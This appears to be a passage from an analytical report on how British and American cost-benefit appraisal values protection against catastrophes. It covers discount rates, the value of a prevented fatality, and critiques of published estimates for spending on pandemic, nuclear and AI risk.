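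Even a large multiple does not justify every precaution. After the Clapham Junction crash killed 35 people in 1988, the public inquiry recommended automatic train protection, which stops a train from passing a red signal. By 1994 the industry estimated that fitting it across the network would cost about £14 million for each death prevented, more than fifteen times the road VPF of the time. The government agreed not to require it. In 1999 a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and 31 people died. The system would have prevented the crash, but that does not prove the earlier decision wrong, because the estimate already allowed for accidents of this kind.

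The nuclear regulator's guidance also calls for a larger multiple where the possible consequences are more severe, which in effect restores part of the premium for large accidents that the surveys did not support. But the guidance applies only to those with a legal duty to control a risk, and no comparable rule requires a government to spend ten times the benefit on preparing for a pandemic.

### Catastrophic risk as a reason to discount the future

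Most protection against disasters costs money now and pays off much later, if ever. Its value in an appraisal therefore depends heavily on the discount rate, the annual rate at which officials reduce the weight of future costs and benefits. A benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the rate. From 2003 until the autumn of 2026 the standard rate was 3.5%. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, give its components:

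> *r* = *δ* + *μg* + *L* = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

The first term, *δ*, reflects a preference for having benefits sooner. The second allows for future people being richer and so gaining less from an extra pound. Here *g* is the expected growth in consumption per person, and *μ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The last term, *L*, allowed for "catastrophic risk".

*L* allows for the chance that a catastrophe will destroy a project's benefits before anyone can enjoy them. On its own, a 1% allowance reduces the weight of a benefit by 18% after 20 years and 63% after a century. The possibility of disaster was therefore a reason to give less weight to future benefits, including future protection against disasters.

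Freeman and Groom found that *L* combined existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of obsolescence "in unspecified quantities". If humanity dies out, a flood barrier is of no further use, so it makes sense to discount its later benefits by the chance of extinction. But if one resident dies, the barrier will still protect whoever lives there next. The risk of obsolescence depends on the project, since a computer system will probably be useless in 30 years and a reservoir will not. If the whole 1% had stood for extinction, it would have implied a 63% chance of it within a century, far above most published estimates.

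This reasoning does not apply to disasters that leave survivors. A severe pandemic, for example, would not make a stock of vaccines worthless, because people would need it then.

### The 2026 review and the rate for "social insurance"

Freeman and Groom recommended removing individual mortality from the calculation and accounting for obsolescence when forecasting each project's benefits. They lowered expected growth to 1.5% and raised *μ* to 1.25. They also subtracted 0.5% for rare economic disasters, because a possible much poorer future is a reason to save more. Their formula then gave 1.875%. They rounded this up to 2% after comparing it with other evidence, including the yields on inflation-linked government bonds.

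To this they added 1% for risk, which brought the rate for ordinary projects to 3%. The 1% is the same size as the old *L*, but the reason for it is different. Most public projects, such as roads and railways, bring larger benefits when the economy is doing well, which is when people need them least. The figure is partly a compromise. Their welfare model supported about 0.5%, their central estimate from financial markets was 1.9%, and experts and other interested parties who answered their survey suggested about 1%.

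By contrast, a pandemic preparedness programme brings little benefit in most years and a very large one when society is in trouble. Freeman and Groom call this "social insurance", and their other examples include protection against war and the largest terrorist attacks. For such projects they replaced the extra 1% with a reduction of 0.5%, giving a rate of 1.5%. A department would need the Treasury's consent to use that rate.

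A programme that produces benefits only when consumption has fallen sharply is worth more than its average benefit in pounds suggests, because a pound matters more to people who have less. With *μ* at 1.25, an extra pound is worth about 2.4 times as much to someone whose consumption has halved (2^1.25 ≈ 2.4).

Both the old and the proposed rates fall for more distant years. The table shows what £1 billion of benefit would be worth today under each schedule.

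| When the benefit arrives | Old rates, from 3.5% | New rates, from 3% | Proposed social insurance rates, from 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 20 | £503 million | £554 million | £742 million |
| Year 50 | £197 million | £251 million | £524 million |
| Year 100 | £51 million | £78 million | £339 million |

The lower rate mainly raises the value of distant benefits. Compared with the ordinary rate, the 1.5% rate would raise the value of preparedness by only about 1.5% if a pandemic arrived next year, but would more than quadruple it if the pandemic arrived in year 100. Yet the reason for the lower rate is that people are poorer during the disaster, which is equally true whenever the disaster happens. If a pandemic cut consumption by 10%, each pound of benefit should count for about 14% more, whether the pandemic came next year or in 50 years.

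A discount rate suits risks to the economy that build up over time. For a sudden disaster, adjusting the estimated benefits themselves would be more accurate. Freeman and Groom accept that analysts can adjust for risk this way, and recommend a fuller analysis of welfare for the largest projects and for effects more than 125 years away.

The transport department assumes that the VPF rises in proportion to income. If it also falls in proportion, a disaster that halves income halves the VPF. Each pound then counts for 2.4 times as much, so preventing a death is worth only about 1.2 times as much in welfare terms as it was before the disaster. An appraisal that used the social insurance rate but kept the VPF at its normal level would count the higher value of each pound without the fall in the VPF that offsets most of it. The argument for the lower rate is therefore much stronger for protecting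 livelihoods than for protecting lives.

### What the Treasury adopted, and the treatment of life and health

HM Treasury updated the Green Book on 28 October 2026 with the new approach to discounting. The University of York (2026), where Freeman is a professor, reports that the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the headline rate of 3% in the Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. Those totals do not show whether ministers accepted the 1.5% social insurance rate, so it is safer to treat it as a proposal than as Treasury policy.

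The headline change also does not settle how officials should discount benefits to life and health. The previous Green Book discounted health at 1.5%, leaving out the 2% for growth because the Treasury reasoned that a year of good health does not lose value as people become richer. This rate is unrelated to the social insurance rate, which is also 1.5%.

Freeman and Groom recommended abolishing the separate discount rate for health. Officials would convert health benefits into pounds for each future year, using a value of health that rises over time, and then discount at the ordinary rate. Freeman and Groom found it acceptable to assume by default that this value grows by about 2% a year, but wanted more research on how the value people place on health changes with income.

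The result depends on that growth rate. For a death prevented in 20 years' time, starting from the current VPF of £2.41 million:

| Method | Value today |
|---|---|
| Constant VPF, discounted at the old health rate of 1.5% | £1.79 million |
| VPF rising by 1.5% a year, discounted at 3% | £1.80 million |
| VPF rising by 2% a year, discounted at 3% | £1.98 million |

With growth of 1.5%, which matches the review's forecast for consumption, the proposed method gives almost the same result as the old one. With growth of 2%, it gives about 10% more, and the gap widens over time. Using 2% for health and 1.5% for the economy would require evidence that the value people place on health rises faster than their incomes.

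Some health economists doubt that health should be discounted like money. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion published in November 2026, Hayden Holmes points out that people cannot save or trade health as they can money. This is true of individuals, but a government can choose between treating patients now and investing in treatments for later, so it has to compare health at different dates. NICE has its own discounting rules, and Holmes says it is still unclear what principle underlies the rate it uses.

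## The cost-benefit argument for spending more on catastrophes

A low discount rate helps the case for disaster preparations only if officials can estimate how many deaths the preparations would prevent. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley try to do this for nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They write about the United States and use an American VSL, several times the British figure. They conclude that the government should spend far more on prevention, even if it cares only about its own citizens and gives no weight to future generations.

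### The argument for the United States

Shulman and Thornley start from the premise that the risk of a global catastrophe is substantial. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. None has ever happened, so they borrow estimates for the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. They treat the three risks as independent and assume that the total risk is the same in every decade.

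> chance of a catastrophe this century = 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%
>
> chance per decade ≈ 1.85%
>
> chance that a given American is killed within ten years ≈ 5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1%

The fraction is 5/9 because at least 5 billion of the world's population of under 9 billion would die. The result is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident over the same period.

In their second premise, Shulman and Thornley project that their measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The items they list come to about $320 billion. Nearly $300 billion of that is for pandemics and would pay for prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network that tests waterways and waste water for unfamiliar pathogens. Nuclear measures and AI safety work would get up to $10 billion each.

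They then value the deaths prevented at $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021:

> American deaths prevented = 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500
>
> value = 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion
>
> value after discounting = $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The final premise is that governments should fund measures whose benefits exceed their costs, and the benefits of $646 billion are well above the $400 billion cost. Most of the assumptions are deliberately unfavourable to the spending. The 7% discount rate is the highest that American guidance uses, and the calculation puts all the costs at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. About 80% of the life years saved would go to Americans already alive. With the department's main VSL of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley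 consider a better estimate, the benefits exceed $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

This calculation doesn't use the 17% or the 1.85%. The probability of catastrophe matters only because it limits how much risk can be removed. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is impossible if the risk is 0.05% a decade, but the same cut gives the same answer whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

### The same sum in sterling

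The table below is an illustration for Britain's 69 million people, not an estimate of what any programme would achieve. It uses the round £2 million from earlier examples and then the current average of £2,411,659 that Transport Scotland lists.

| Cut in each person's risk of death | Statistical deaths prevented | Value at £2 million each | Value at the current VPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 69,000 | £138 billion | £166 billion |
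| A tenth of that | 6,900 | £13.8 billion | £16.6 billion |
| A hundredth of that | 690 | £1.4 billion | £1.7 billion |

The top row is more generous than Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which assumes that the risk of a catastrophe falls by 0.1 percentage points and that 4 in 9 people might survive one. On their assumptions, the benefit to Britain is about £92 billion before discounting. Their measures would cost roughly £320 billion, so Britain could not justify paying for all of them alone unless they worked several times better than the minimum.

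But Britain would not have to fund the whole set. A £1 billion programme breaks even if it prevents about 415 statistical deaths, which means cutting each resident's risk of death by 6 in a million, about a quarter of the annual risk of dying on British roads. Some of the nuclear measures would cost hardly anything. Two of them, from a 2021 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, are commitments to keep AI out of nuclear command systems and to avoid cyber operations against other countries' nuclear command systems.

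### How likely the catastrophes are

Ord's probabilities are one person's judgements, although Shulman and Thornley cite others of a similar size. In a 2008 poll of people attending a conference on catastrophic risk, the median answers were a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause human extinction. The nuclear figure also depends on the assumption that smoke from burning cities would cause a worldwide famine, which some climate researchers doubt. Leaving out nuclear war would lower the total for the century from 17% to about 13%.

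The AI estimates are the most dated. Ord's 10% combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's potential, for example by causing extinction. In 2022, machine learning researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2059. A year later, a larger survey brought that date forward to 2047, and AI has since advanced so quickly that even 2047 looks late. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that the newer survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and that the means were above 10%.

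So experts have changed their estimates of the size of the AI risk much less than their estimates of when it will arrive. If all of Ord's 10% fell evenly over the next two decades, AI alone would contribute about 5% per decade instead of 1%. That earlier risk would make prevention more urgent but leave less time for slow measures to work.

### What the measures would achieve

The cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points is the least supported number in the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours that differ only in the things we are uncertain about. They claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds. This makes the number easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. They also acknowledge that experts disagree about how their nuclear proposals would affect the risk.

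The reduction in risk would not have to be much smaller than assumed for the argument to fail. On the paper's most cautious assumptions, the measures break even if they cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If the effect were a tenth of what the paper assumes, $400 billion would buy about $65 billion of benefits.

They have a better argument for the pandemic measures that doesn't involve global catastrophes. One estimate put the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, including lost output as well as deaths. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the yearly risk is around 1%. Cutting that risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year ($16 trillion × 0.2%), slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost. The size of the cut is still a guess, but the figures for loss and frequency are based on past pandemics.

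If ordinary pandemics justify the pandemic spending, AI safety work only has to justify its own $10 billion. With the same VSL and discount rate as before, that sum breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. This is a very modest requirement for anyone who thinks the risk is 1% or more. But no one can check whether a research programme meets it, and a programme that also helped companies build dangerous systems sooner could increase the risk.

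### Whether a price from road safety still applies

A cut of 0.1 percentage points is 100 in 100,000, which is 14 to 50 times as large as the reductions people priced in the 1982 survey. HM Treasury describes the VPF as the value of "small changes in fatality risks" and tells officials to check whether a standard price comes from a setting very different from the one they are assessing.

The 1982 answers don't support assuming that what people would pay rises in proportion to the cut in risk. If offers for car safety had kept rising as slowly as they did between the survey's two features, drivers would have paid about £170 for a cut of 100 in 100,000. That implies a value of £170,000 per death, a seventh of what their answers implied for a cut of 5 in 100,000. It would be a mistake to use that figure, because respondents paid so little attention to the size of the risk. The 1997 interviews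 behind today's VPF did involve risks of 1 in 1,000 and more, but respondents weighed those risks against an injury, not against money.

Wealth sets a firmer limit on the size of risk reduction the VPF can price. At the current VPF, cutting the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth about £2,400 per person, or nearly £10,000 for a family of four. Many families could pay that over ten years. But multiplying the VPF by the whole population gives £166 trillion, more than fifty times Britain's yearly output. The VPF is therefore a rough but usable price for reductions of the size Shulman and Thornley consider, but it increasingly overstates the value of much larger ones.

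People in the surveys also valued their own safety on the assumption that the world would continue after their deaths. In a global catastrophe, their children and friends would probably die too, and money saved for heirs would be useless. Shulman and Thornley suggest valuing the prevention of such deaths more highly, by analogy with the premium that some agencies accept for cancer. They may be right that people dread nuclear winter more than a car crash, but the British surveys that looked for a premium on large transport accidents found none.

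Passing a cost-benefit test may not be enough either, because governments can't afford every project that passes. Shulman and Thornley recalculate the benefit at $100,000 per QALY and get about $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American medical researchers often cite, the benefit would halve and the full set of measures would fail. Shulman and Thornley consider that threshold out of date, and with their preferred figure of a 0.5-point cut in risk, the measures would pass even at $50,000.

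### Deaths abroad

The American calculation leaves out about 96% of the people the measures would protect. A British one would leave out more than 99%, since HM Treasury's guidance normally measures social value for UK society alone. This is the largest omission in the argument. Counting foreign lives at even a small fraction of the value of domestic ones would outweigh most of the doubts about the VPF.

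Shulman and Thornley point out that American officials have included harm to foreigners when estimating the cost of carbon emissions. They also show that a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. Cooperation matters even more to Britain, which gets a much smaller share of the benefit from any worldwide reduction in risk.

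### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones considers AI alone, and asks how much the United States should spend on making it safer if companies are going to build it anyway. He begins with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He then notes that at a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

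In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and spending that lowers a one-off risk of extinction. Future generations count for nothing. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, the best share satisfies:

> *s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. Jones first tries cautious values of *η* = 0.01, *δ* = 1% and *v* = 180, which give 1.8% of GDP.

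Jones's full baseline assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very low or spending did too little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he recommended spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

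In the baseline result, the spending costs more than the reduction in risk is worth. Ten years of spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person with a VSL of $10 million. But spending 15.8% of average consumption, which Jones puts at $56,000 a year, costs about $88,000 per person over ten years. The equations in the March 2025 paper seem to use ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption as the cost. With all ten years of cost included, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. The simulations use the same equations, so the 8.1% is also too high.

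Jones's $100,000 is still a fair estimate of the value of removing the whole 1% risk, at least if people could pay that much, but we can't use it to work out how much to spend on measures that remove only part of the risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) report that society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid extinction by AI, even if the risk is around 1%. Their estimate also assumes that the payment removes the risk entirely.

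Jones also assumes that spending reduces risk much less than Shulman and Thornley do. With Jones's baseline numbers, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of Shulman and Thornley's minimum. Jones may be too pessimistic about the first few billion dollars, since Shulman and Thornley put current spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year and the best projects may still lack funding. Neither assumption is based on measurement, and whether the spending passes a cost-benefit test depends on which one is used.

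Slowing AI down would also make people wait longer for new medicines and higher incomes, which neither calculation takes into account. In slides from a talk, Jones (2025) asks what one-off risk of extinction would be worth accepting for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. His answer is 33% if the value of extra consumption falls slowly as people get richer, and 2% or less if it falls faster. If AI also halved death rates, even quite cautious people would accept about 25%. Growiec and Prettner assume growth of 30% a year and find that the highest acceptable risk is 0.28%. The models' results differ too much to guide policy on slowing AI. This problem is much smaller for safety research, which need not delay AI's benefits.

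### Longtermism and altruistic willingness to pay

Shulman and Thornley rely on cost-benefit analysis partly because they think governments cannot use the best-known argument for preventing extinction, which comes from longtermism. Longtermists are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, and they argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. If so, almost any sacrifice today would be worth making for a tiny reduction in the risk. Voters would soon remove a government that acted on this argument by, for example, cutting pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies.

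Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy, because the most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test and later ones add less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk. If early detection has already halved the second chance, the same laboratories would remove only 0.25 points. The example is sound, but Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much risk would remain under each policy, so "almost as much" is a conjecture.

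Cost-benefit analysis would do little to justify spending on refuges, which would shelter a few thousand people who could later rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley instead turn to altruistic willingness to pay, the amount people would give to uphold their moral commitments. If each American would give $5 a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. In Britain, £5 each would come to £345 million. They suggest that longtermists should try to persuade the public to value such projects more, and not press governments to spend beyond what the public is willing to pay. The $5 is hypothetical, and a survey to measure the actual amount would face the same problems as the surveys behind the VPF.

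Ord objected that this sets aside moral reasons that governments can use. Many people think it would be especially bad for their generation to be the one that ended humanity, perhaps because they feel indebted to earlier generations. Such views go beyond cost-benefit analysis without demanding unlimited sacrifice. Even someone who gives future people equal weight can accept limits on what a government may force its citizens to give up, just as most people who give foreigners equal weight accept such limits. Ord's own proposal was modest. He wanted to raise spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, from less than a thousandth of a percent of gross world product, and perhaps eventually to 1%.

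Thornley replied that he and Shulman had meant only the argument from the huge number of future lives. He agreed that other longtermist arguments are not too demanding, but said a government can't use them to work out how much risk a measure must remove per $1 billion to be worth funding. He is right that a budget needs a cut-off, but analysts can apply one in a cost-benefit analysis only if someone can estimate how much risk the measure removes, and for AI those estimates are little better than guesses.

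### How British appraisal could handle these risks

British governments already spend heavily on protection without pricing its benefits. According to HM Treasury's guidance, peace and security are hard to value in money, so officials typically judge defence proposals by cost-effectiveness, comparing the costs of different ways to reach a given goal. Ministers could treat engineered pandemics or hostile uses of AI the same way. They would not need the VPF, because they would choose the goal for political and moral reasons, as Ord would allow. Officials would still have to estimate how much each option reduced the risk.

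In 2020 the economist David Miles and two colleagues compared the costs of the first COVID-19 lockdown with the value of the lives it might have saved, using NICE's threshold of £30,000 per QALY instead of the VPF. Their lowest estimate of the costs was 40% above their highest estimate of the benefits. At the Treasury's £70,000 per QALY, the benefits in that comparison would have been about two-thirds higher than the costs. In their more realistic scenarios, where costs were more than five times the benefits at £30,000 per QALY, costs would still have exceeded benefits.
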